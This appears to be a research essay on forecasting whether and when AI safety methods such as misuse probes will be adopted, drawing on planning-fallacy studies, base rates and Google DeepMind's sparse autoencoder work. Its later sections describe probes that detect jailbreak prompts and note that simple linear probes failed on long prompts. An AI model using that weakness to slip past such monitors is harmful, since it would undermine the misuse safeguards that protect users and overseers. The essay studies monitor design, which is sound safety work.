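They do complicate the argument from psychological distance. Trope and Liberman treat obstacles as part of the "how" of an action, so thinking concretely ought to bring them to mind. These students thought about "how" in some detail, for work they planned to finish within two weeks, but hardly mentioned obstacles. Similarly, an engineer could describe every step of installing a misuse probe, from reading the activations to setting the threshold, without mentioning that the product team might reject it. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite evidence that making a detailed plan sometimes increases optimism.

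### Hours of work and the finishing date

The fourth experiment used a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who made their predictions without special instructions expected to finish it in 5.5 days but took 6.8. The tutorial itself took up very little of that time, so a student could have estimated the hour of work perfectly and still been wrong about the finish date by more than a day.

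Researchers distinguish between time on task and completion date. According to Wiese and colleagues, people underestimate the completion date more because it also depends on competing activities, interruptions, delays and procrastination. *Looking at the World from a Distance*, Kanten's doctoral thesis on time predictions, describes an earlier study in which Buehler's group asked people for both estimates on the same tasks. The predicted dates were too early, but the estimates of working time were about right on average.

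Estimates of working time can be wrong too. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting up to 15 minutes and found that people overestimated the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones. Installing a probe is more like a software project than like these short tasks, and Kanten notes that experts' estimates of working hours on software projects are often too low.

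Deadlines had a large effect on when students finished. In the second study, 62 students had deadlines for their academic work, an average of 12.9 days away. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with their deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.23). In the think-aloud study, where students wrote down the deadline before predicting, their predictions also correlated with the deadlines.

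For a misuse probe, the closest thing to a deadline may be the release of the company's next model. A forecaster who considers only the remaining engineering could estimate that work correctly and still misjudge when the probe will be used by most of a year.

### Distance can lengthen or shorten an estimate

Kanten (2011), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Predictions of Task Duration*, found that students' estimates of working time were up to 60% longer when they imagined doing a task a year from now rather than soon. If distant tasks seem simpler, we would expect shorter estimates instead. Estimates were also longer when the task was hypothetical or when an earlier exercise had put students in an abstract frame of mind.

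Kanten argues that an hour seems shorter from a distance, so a task seems to need more hours. In one experiment, students in an abstract frame of mind drew a shorter line to represent an hour. People don't expect distance to raise estimates. When Kanten and a colleague asked second-year psychology students how distance would affect estimates of the time needed to type up 50 pages of an old diary, the students predicted that it would lower the estimates.

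The explanation depends on a link between distance and abstraction that has since turned out to be weak, although the effect on estimates could be real for some other reason. Kanten also did not measure how long the tasks took. For a job that takes 16 hours, adding 60% corrects a typical guess of 10 hours but makes a typical guess of 16 hours nearly 10 hours too long.

Other studies point the other way. Kanten describes a 2006 experiment by Armor and Sackett in which people expected to need less time for the first half of a scavenger hunt when the hunt was hypothetical. Kanten suggests that the hunt was engaging enough to make people optimistic and that the tasks in the 2011 experiments were not. *The role of temporal distance on forecasting the difficulty of goal pursuits* reports that people rated tasks connected with their goals as easier at every future date than now. But a task can seem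 both easy and long, so these ratings don't show how much time people expected the tasks to take.

The complexity of the task also seems to matter. *Reversals of task duration estimates* argues that when people judge how long others will take, thinking about "how" instead of "why" shortens their estimates for simple tasks and lengthens them for complex ones. A funder who thinks through how a company would adopt a probe might then expect adoption to take longer, while thinking through how the company would change one setting might shorten the estimate.

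All these studies asked about the work itself. In *Planning for the near and distant future*, Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010) studied predictions of when a task will be complete. Wiese and colleagues cite them for the finding that people predict longer completion times when prompted to think about obstacles, but they also cite two studies in which similar prompts made no difference. If obstacles are what matters, distance should change a predicted date mainly by changing whether people think of any. The effect could go either way, since a near task might make people think of a clash in next week's calendar, or only of a neat plan for the week.

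There is no standard correction for distance yet. Someone who adds 60% to every estimate about 2030, or subtracts it, is relying on one side of an unresolved disagreement.

### From student assignments to research

An honours thesis is a small research project, so generalising from these students to professional researchers is not a large step. The explanation should apply even more strongly to predicting when research will be used, because much of what delays its use lies outside the researcher's own plan. Researchers can schedule their experiments, but they may not know that the company's security team is about to reorganise. Like the students, they can also explain away past disappointments. If a company ignored a researcher's last method because a manager left, the researcher may see no reason to expect trouble with the next one.

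A thesis, however, has a known end point. The student has to hand in a document, and 33 of the 37 did so during the study. A safety method may never reach the point of use. The planning fallacy is about *when* a task will finish, and we can learn little from it about *whether* the task can be finished, which is the larger uncertainty for much alignment research.

The definition also requires similar past tasks, since a forecaster cannot neglect evidence that does not exist. Kahneman and Tversky describe predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia as "essentially unique", because there is so little relevant past experience. Similarly, someone who wrongly predicts that a new theory of machine reasoning will be useful by 2028 may not be committing the planning fallacy. The term fits wrong predictions about misuse probes better, because companies have installed many other kinds of classifier.

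Adoption also depends on other people, and people seem to forecast other people's work differently from their own. In their final experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 new students information about those who had done the tutorial without special instructions, including their deadlines and predictions. The students who did the tutorial had predicted it would take 5.5 days on average, and it took them 6.8. The new students, acting as observers, predicted 8.5 days and were far more likely to mention possible problems. The observers' predictions were too pessimistic instead of too optimistic, and were no more accurate.

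Researchers are insiders when they forecast their own experiments but outsiders to what a company will do with the results, so they could be too optimistic about the first part and too pessimistic about the second. A funder is an outsider to both. But the observers' pessimism may have been specific to this task, because the students finished the tutorial earlier than they said they usually finished assignments. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when people take longer than usual.

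Not every kind of project runs badly late. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the project management literature, examines a set of projects with only small, nearly constant time overruns and "little or no planning fallacy". It's reasonable to suspect that a safety researcher's predicted date is too early, but we can't tell by how much from the psychology alone.

### Four steps that each look about even

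Someone who judges each step without bias can still misjudge how likely they all are to succeed. Suppose a researcher has built a new misuse probe and tested it on a small model. Before a company uses it, the probe has to work on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and do better than a simple baseline, such as the classifier the company already has. It must then raise few enough false alarms on real traffic to be usable. If a service handles ten million harmless conversations a day, a 0.1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. Finally, the company has to decide to adopt it.

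The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Each one assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a current frontier model | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Beats a simple baseline | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Has tolerable false alarms on real traffic | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Is adopted | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The probe has a 7.5% chance of being used, although each step seems at least 50% likely to succeed. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

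Small errors also build up. A forecaster who overestimates the probability of each step by 0.1 gets $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or about 15%, twice the correct figure. Someone who has spent a year on the probe could easily be that optimistic.

The same method can make research look further from use than it is, for example if someone forgets that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. A probe that works on a frontier model, beats the existing classifier and rarely raises false alarms might have a 0.8 chance of adoption, even if most probes are never adopted. Using that figure would raise the total to 12%.

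The table also treats every failure as final. A team whose probe raises too many false alarms will probably try to fix it, and another company may agree if the first refuses. If the team gets one more attempt at each step, with the same odds, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.75 at three of the steps and from 0.6 to 0.84 at the other. The overall chance becomes 35%, nearly five times the original figure. That is probably too high, because whatever caused the first failure will often cause a second. Still, a low estimate from a chain of steps is convincing only if the forecaster has considered what people would do after a failure.

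### Why typical times do not add up

If all four steps succeed and each typically takes three months, a forecast of one year is too early.

The time a step takes is usually lopsided. A three-month step can't finish more than three months early, but it can easily finish six months late. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If $Z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve, each step takes

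$$T = 3e^{0.8Z} \text{ months.}$$

The median is three months, so half of such steps take longer than that. The 0.8, usually written $\sigma$ (sigma), sets the spread. With this invented value, about two-thirds of steps take between 1.3 and 6.7 months. A few very slow steps pull the mean above the median, to $3e^{0.8^2/2}$, or 4.13 months.

The four steps take 16.5 months on average, which is the sum of their means. If the steps are independent, the median total is about 15 months, which is more than the sum of their medians because one slow step often uses up more time than the quick ones save. The chance of finishing all four within 12 months is only about 31%, and there is about a 10% chance that they take more than 26 months.

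So a forecaster could be right about the typical length of every step and still misjudge the total by three months, even without the planning fallacy or any other bias. Part of the lateness in real projects may have the same cause.

It could also explain some of the thesis students' results. A "best guess" might mean the single most likely date, which for a lopsided distribution like this one is earlier than the median. For one of the steps above, the most likely time is 1.6 months, and only 21% of such steps finish by then. If the students meant their guesses this way, it's not very surprising that 30% of them met theirs. The second study is harder to explain this way, because those students said they were 74% certain of finishing in time and only 37% did.

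The 15-month figure depends on the steps being independent. If one cause, such as the availability of engineers, speeds up or slows down all four steps in proportion, the median total falls back to 12 months, the same as the simple sum. The mean is still 16.5 months, but the worst delays are longer, with the slowest tenth of projects taking more than 33 months.

A forecast with a date needs both calculations. The time estimates assume that every step succeeds, which had a 7.5% chance in the original table. If quick projects are no more likely to succeed than slow ones, and the steps are independent, the chance that a company uses the probe within a year is $0.075 \times 0.31$, or about 2%. A funder told that each step is "about even" and takes "about three months" might well have guessed 50%.

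## Inside views, outside views and the choice of comparison cases

Multiplying the chances of four steps is careful, but every number comes from thinking about one probe and one company. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call a forecast built from the details of the case an inside view. An outside view is based only on how a class of similar projects turned out, without trying to foresee how this one will unfold. For example, a forecaster could ask what happened to the last fifty methods that got this far.

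Kahneman and Lovallo argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, which makes them too optimistic because they anchor on their own plans. The same habit can also make them too cautious, because they don't notice how risks average out over many decisions. A funder might refuse a grant with only a 10% chance of producing something a company will use. But if the funder makes 20 such grants and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. So a funder could overestimate every project's chances and still turn down too many projects.

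### A curriculum for Israeli schools

Kahneman's example dates from 1976, when he was helping to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, each team member estimated in writing how many months the team would need to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30.

Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development what had happened to other teams at a similar stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. When Kahneman asked whether this team had any advantage over the others, the expert said he thought it was slightly below average in resources and potential.

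The team set the forecast aside, kept going, and finished about eight years later. The expert had already known about the other teams when writing down an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. Similarly, the thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' work remembered missing earlier predictions but did not use that memory when making new ones.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman adds that the ministry had lost interest by the time the curriculum arrived, and nobody ever used it. The expert had estimated how many teams finished their curricula, which gave no indication of how many curricula schools adopted. Forecasting whether research will be applied therefore requires data on whether similar past work was applied.

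The story is weak evidence for the outside view. The figures came from one person's memory, and people retell the story because the outside view turned out to be right.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting turns the expert's answer into a procedure. Margin Notes' *The Outside View*, a summary of Kahneman's book, gives these steps, shown here with the misuse probe:

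1. Choose a reference class. This might be every published method for monitoring a language model that its inventors had tested on a small model.
2. Collect the statistics. Count how many of those methods a company went on to use, and how long each one took.
3. Take the result as the starting forecast. If companies used four methods out of 50, start at 8%. This share is the base rate.
4. Adjust only for specific reasons to think this probe differs from the rest.

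Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report offers a rule for how far to adjust when the forecast is a quantity, such as a number of months. Start from the average of the reference class, $\bar{y}$, and move toward the intuitive guess, $g$, only as far as such guesses have deserved:

$$\text{forecast} = \bar{y} + r\,(g - \bar{y})$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between past guesses and past outcomes. Suppose similar methods took 24 months on average, a researcher guesses 10 months, and $r$ is 0.4. The forecast is then 24 − 0.4 × (24 − 10), or 18.4 months. If past guesses had no correlation with outcomes, $r$ is zero and the forecast is 24 months. Using the rule requires a record of past guesses, which few researchers or funders keep.

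A good base rate may also have little influence once someone has heard a vivid case. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an experiment in which Freymuth and Ronan (2004) asked people to choose between two treatments for an invented disease, one of which always had a 50% success rate. When the other had a 90% success rate, 90% of people chose it after a story about a patient who had done well, but only 39% did after a story about a patient who had done badly. When it had a 30% success rate, 78% chose it after a good story and 7% after a bad one. A funder who has just heard how one company came to install a probe may likewise give that story more weight than the base rate.

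Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use reference class forecasting for non-routine projects, in addition to traditional forecasts. Even a non-routine bridge can be compared with dozens of earlier bridges, but new safety research often has no similar set of past cases.

### What people came to call the outside view

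People who write about the future of AI have often appealed to the outside view without having a reference class at all. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the meanings they gave the phrase, from memories of hundreds of conversations. Besides reference class forecasting, they included:

- extending a trend
- averaging the answers of several methods
- deferring to a survey of experts
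- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction

Kokotajlo's list of so-called inside views was just as mixed, ranging from detailed causal models to deferring to a few trusted people. One item, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive, was on both lists.

Kokotajlo thinks most of the methods people call the "outside view" are sometimes reasonable, but objects that the label gives them the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Only about a fifth of the uses of the term seemed to involve a reference class. For example, a funder might double every researcher's predicted delay and call this the outside view. The name fits if the doubling is based on a record of past delays. But if the funder chose the number because it felt about right, it is another intuition, and it ignores any bias in the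 other direction. Kokotajlo advised people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and to name the method instead.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He predicted that people who wanted a particular answer would keep choosing comparisons that gave it and call the result reference class forecasting. Under the stricter test he proposed, a forecaster is drawing an analogy rather than taking the outside view if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another. In his view, the experiments that support the outside view all had people predict another case of the same kind, such as how late they would finish their Christmas shopping this year, given how late they had been in earlier years.

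Another commenter objected that this is a difference of degree, since even the shopper has to judge that this December will be like the last ten. That seems right, but the test is still useful because some judgments of similarity are much easier to defend than others.

Others thought Kokotajlo's advice went too far. One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to drop those. The reviewer instead recommended pausing before using the term, considering something more specific, and asking other people what they mean by it. Another reader defended the broad senses, arguing that the methods on one list are ways of finding patterns, while those on the other are ways of finding mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder rule sensible but stood by the original advice. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the slogan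 has helped or harmed real conversations, and Kokotajlo suggested polling people about this.

The milder rule is probably enough for an applicability estimate. A funder who is told that a project has a 5% chance of success on "the outside view" can ask which past cases the figure comes from, how many there were, and what counted as success. There may have been no cases, in which case the 5% is a guess.

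### One hundred and one promising papers

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) counted how many promising findings in medicine reached clinical use. They collected 101 papers, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that by 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one positive trial. Only five of the 101 were in licensed clinical use, and only one of those was widely used.

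That gives a base rate of about 5% for licensed use over roughly two decades. The figure is imprecise because it rests on only five successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The rate comes from papers whose authors had promised a clinical application, so such a promise is evidently weak evidence by itself that licensed use will follow.

Having an author from industry on a paper was associated with a tenfold increase in the rate of testing in humans, and industry support with a threefold increase. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that already looked best. Either way, a forecaster who knows a company is involved has reason to use a different base rate.

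A good laboratory result may be less informative. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* also describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. A funder who expects companies to adopt the safety methods with the best test scores is assuming a more orderly process than the one that selected these stroke treatments.

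Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2008 to measure delay. They took 32 medical interventions that had been tested in highly cited clinical studies and traced each one back to its first description. The median lag was 24 years. Because the sample included only interventions that had got that far, the figure measures how long success took but can't be used to estimate how often it happened.

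Neither number applies directly to AI safety. A new drug needs years of trials and a regulator's approval, while a company can install a probe whenever it likes. For that reason alone, 24 years is far too long an estimate for a misuse probe, and 5% may be too low. But human bodies change little over decades, so a drug stays useful despite the delay, whereas a probe fits one model's activations and may need retraining before anyone uses it. By Yudkowsky's test, the 101 papers are an analogy for AI safety research and not a reference class, since they resemble one another far more than any of them resembles work on a probe. They are still a reason not to start from an estimate of 50%.

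### Looking back from the successes

Other studies trace inventions already in use back to the research they depended on. Their results vary widely. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of such research, describes one dispute in medicine. Comroe and Dripps found that 40% of the research articles essential to later clinical advances had not been clinically oriented when they appeared. Grant and colleagues later put the share of basic research at 2% to 21% using a revised method, and at 8% using clinical guidelines. They called the earlier result "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Some of the gap may come from definitions, since research can lack a clinical aim without being basic.

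How far back a study looks also affects what it finds. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapon systems back about 20 years and found that undirected basic research had supplied almost none of the important steps. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, traced five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, back about 50 years. It attributed about 70% of the important steps to research with no practical mission. The studies also covered different inventions and had sponsors with different interests, but a 20-year limit was bound to miss much of the older science.

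The same could happen with misuse probes. Someone who looked back three years from Google's probes would find mostly engineering, such as the work on long prompts, while someone who looked back many decades would find the statistics of linear classifiers, which are much older than language models.

Even a flawless study of this kind estimates only how much of the research behind successful inventions was basic. It doesn't give the base rate a funder needs, which is how much basic research leads to successful inventions. Suppose 100 important papers lie behind a set of treatments, and 40 of them were basic. If scientists published 4,000 basic papers and 600 applied ones in the same period, a basic paper had a 1% chance of being among the important ones and an applied paper had a 10% chance. The same 40% figure could occur with either kind of research having the higher success rate, depending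 on how many papers of each kind led to no treatment. A list of safety methods now in use at AI companies has the same limitation unless someone also lists the methods that nobody used.

### The same evidence with different base rates

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if a method will be used by the probability of seeing it if the method won't be. For example, if 80% of the methods companies end up using had an early trial on one of the company's own models, compared with 20% of the methods they never use, then such a trial of a new probe would have a likelihood ratio of 4.

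To combine this with a base rate $p$, convert the base rate to odds and multiply:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = 4 \times \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

With a base rate of 5%, the odds rise fourfold from 0.053 to 0.21, a probability of 17%. With a base rate of 30%, they rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%. Two funders with these different base rates could agree completely about the probe and its trial but disagree about whether it is likely to succeed. To get from 5% to 63%, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 33.

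Both base rates could be defensible. The 5% might come from the medical papers, and the 30% (an invented figure) from methods that a company's researchers developed for its own models. A forecaster who finds the two classes equally suitable can average the rates to get 17.5%. Updating on the evidence then gives 46%, as long as the evidence is equally strong in both classes.

Choosing what counts as success has just as large an effect. The table applies the same evidence to the four outcomes in the medical count.

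| What counts as success | Share of the 101 papers | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in a randomised trial | 27% | 59% |
| At least one positive trial | 19% | 48% |
| Licensed clinical use | 5% | 17% |
| Wide clinical use | 1% | 4% |

A forecaster can also count the same fact twice. If the reference class contains only methods that teams had already tried on a company's models, the base rate already reflects that early trial, so the trial should not raise the forecast again. A narrower class avoids some later adjustments, but it usually contains fewer cases. For example, splitting the five licensed treatments by disease would leave very few cases in each class.

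### Base rates while AI progress is fast

All these figures come from a time when people did the research without much help from AI. Mathematics shows how wrong an old base rate can now be. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The old record implies fewer than one a year, and the new rate is at least 70 times higher.

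The number of successes is hard to interpret, though, without the number of attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so about 9% led to a result. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Someone using these figures to predict whether AI will solve the next problem would have to decide which set of problems the new one resembles.

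Forecasters who specialise in careful prediction also missed the speed of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. These are the average probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred:

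| AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outside view may not be to blame for this. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Extending a trend also relies on past data, and it handles change better than a fixed base rate does. The questions favored the rule somewhat, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

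Later forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate, with some too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts by 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They slightly overestimated progress on a programming test.

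Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Kokotajlo had also been a little too optimistic. His 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, written with colleagues, describes future progress in great detail. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

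These results are evidence against using an old base rate to estimate what AI systems can do. They don't show whether safety methods, once developed, have become more likely to be used.

### Which parts of the research get faster

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI systems choose experiments. They set eight AI research problems, such as making models resist adversarial prompts. A model or one of 24 recruited experts decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Models and experts had the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as each problem's best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the weaker run's final score. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

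This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The first trend is relevant to forecasting how soon an experiment will be finished, and the second to forecasting how good the method will be.

The problems were unusually tidy, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, because each came with a fast, reliable score, which real safety research often lacks. When they withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a structural component new to the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so the lack of novelty is a poor reason to prefer people for this type of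 work.

*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Those preferences may be a poor guide to which proposals lead to useful methods, and the test did not track the proposals' outcomes.

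Faster experiments help only with the experimental part of the delay. If experiments take $E$ months, AI makes them $k$ times faster, and everything else takes $A$ months, the total is

$$T = \frac{E}{k} + A$$

If experiments and other work take 12 months each, speeding up the experiments by a factor of 2.3 cuts the total from 24 months to about 17. Even if the experiments took no time, the other work would still take 12 months. The factor of 2.3 is only an illustration, because the experts in *TasteVal* had an AI agent to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Researchers outside the test are free to use AI for those tasks too.

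### From faster results to use

Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results when writing *The Mathocalypse* three days after their release. One result is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation common in engineering, but the improvement is so slight that Aaronson did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. Three days is very little time for applying mathematics, and Aaronson had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

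In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They want to study and reform such bottlenecks, so they are not predicting that trials will always take this long. The article announces a new research organisation and sets out its worldview, but offers little evidence about how fast organisations adopt new technology.

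In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters who underestimated AI test scores overestimated the spread of climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the true figure was 0.01 million. Building those machines requires money, materials and permission as well as better ideas.

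AI companies' sales are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers adopted AI faster than even enthusiasts expected. However, they were buying a finished product, whereas a safety method usually reaches a company as a paper that its engineers must turn into something they can run.

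Moving research into use may be less of a bottleneck in AI safety than in medicine. A handful of companies build the most capable models and replace them often, and no regulator has to license a probe that detects misuse. AI that writes code can also shorten the engineering that adoption requires. Adoption still depends on whether the company has staff to check the alarms, whether the method slows the product down, and whether someone in charge wants it.

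A forecaster can therefore use a separate base rate for each step. In the medical count, 27 of the 101 technologies reached a randomised trial, 19 of those 27 had a positive one, and five of those 19 were in licensed use by 2003. If AI triples the speed at which researchers produce and test safety methods, the forecaster has reason to revise the AI safety equivalents of the first two rates, but much less reason to revise the last, which depends on what organisations do with a method that works.

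Faster research could even lower the overall base rate of adoption. Suppose researchers publish 100 safety methods a year and companies adopt five of them. If AI raises output to 1,000 methods a year and companies adopt 20, the number adopted quadruples, but the chance that any one method is adopted falls from 5% to 2%.

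## What happened to alignment agendas that were expected to be useful

Alignment research has some well-documented cases but no base rate, which would require a list of past agendas, a record of what people expected from each, and a count of how many reached use. The most fully documented case is sparse autoencoders, a method for reading a model's activations. The Google DeepMind team that worked on them has published what it hoped for, how it tested that hope, and why it changed course.

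### Hopes for sparse autoencoders

A misuse probe checks a model's activations for one property, which someone has to choose in advance. Interpretability researchers would like to identify everything the activations represent. Looking at each number in the activations separately doesn't work, because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites activations in a form people might be able to read. It turns the activations $x$ of one token into a much longer list of numbers called latents, $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the few latents that are not zero. In a common version, training minimises

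$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The DeepMind team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Ideally, each latent corresponds to something a person can name. One seemed to respond to question marks, for example.

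Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the original hope as getting a readable version of any activation, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. Someone worried about cyberattacks, for example, could have looked for a latent that meant "harmful intent" instead of training a probe to detect such intent.

In an earlier progress update, a Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team measured progress by how faithfully an SAE could reconstruct the activations with a given number of active latents. The work went well by that measure. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported a design that improved the trade-off between faithful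 reconstruction and using few latents.

Nobody knew what the measure meant in practice. A perfect copy would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team did not know how much error a useful tool could tolerate. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the team's leader, recalls not learning much in the first half of 2024. The numbers improved during that time, so an outsider reading the papers could reasonably have thought SAEs were getting closer to use.

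### A prediction about new attacks

The team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) then tested a falsifiable prediction and published the result in March 2025. They expected a probe built from a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar attacks better than an ordinary linear probe. They reasoned that a linear probe uses every number in the activations and can learn accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up only the relevant concepts.

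They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless but harmful-looking requests that weren't in the training data.

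The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe using the single best latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using around 20 latents handled familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of the prediction. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

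Part of the reason seems to be that the SAEs lost useful information. When the team trained linear probes on the activations the SAEs reconstructed, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed the data before the final test, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

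One task can't settle whether a method is useful, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won on theirs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match SAEs in several uses where SAEs had looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes researchers who wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they built a strong enough baseline. These findings are not fully independent of Smith and colleagues' result, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects. Smith and colleagues also cite a study of biology misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

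The team had also underestimated plain linear probes. It was surprised by how well they worked in the experiment, and suggested that people could use them "today" to monitor the most capable models with little compute. By January 2026 Google had misuse probes running in Gemini, so that forecast held up within ten months.

However, the simplest linear probe later failed on long prompts on Gemini, a weakness the test had not revealed. When choosing jailbreaks for the test, the team had avoided very long ones because they slowed the work down.

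### The change of direction

In March 2025 the team reduced its work on SAEs. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They did expect SAEs to remain one tool among several.

In December the team went further, announcing that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose problems on which it could measure success using existing models. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

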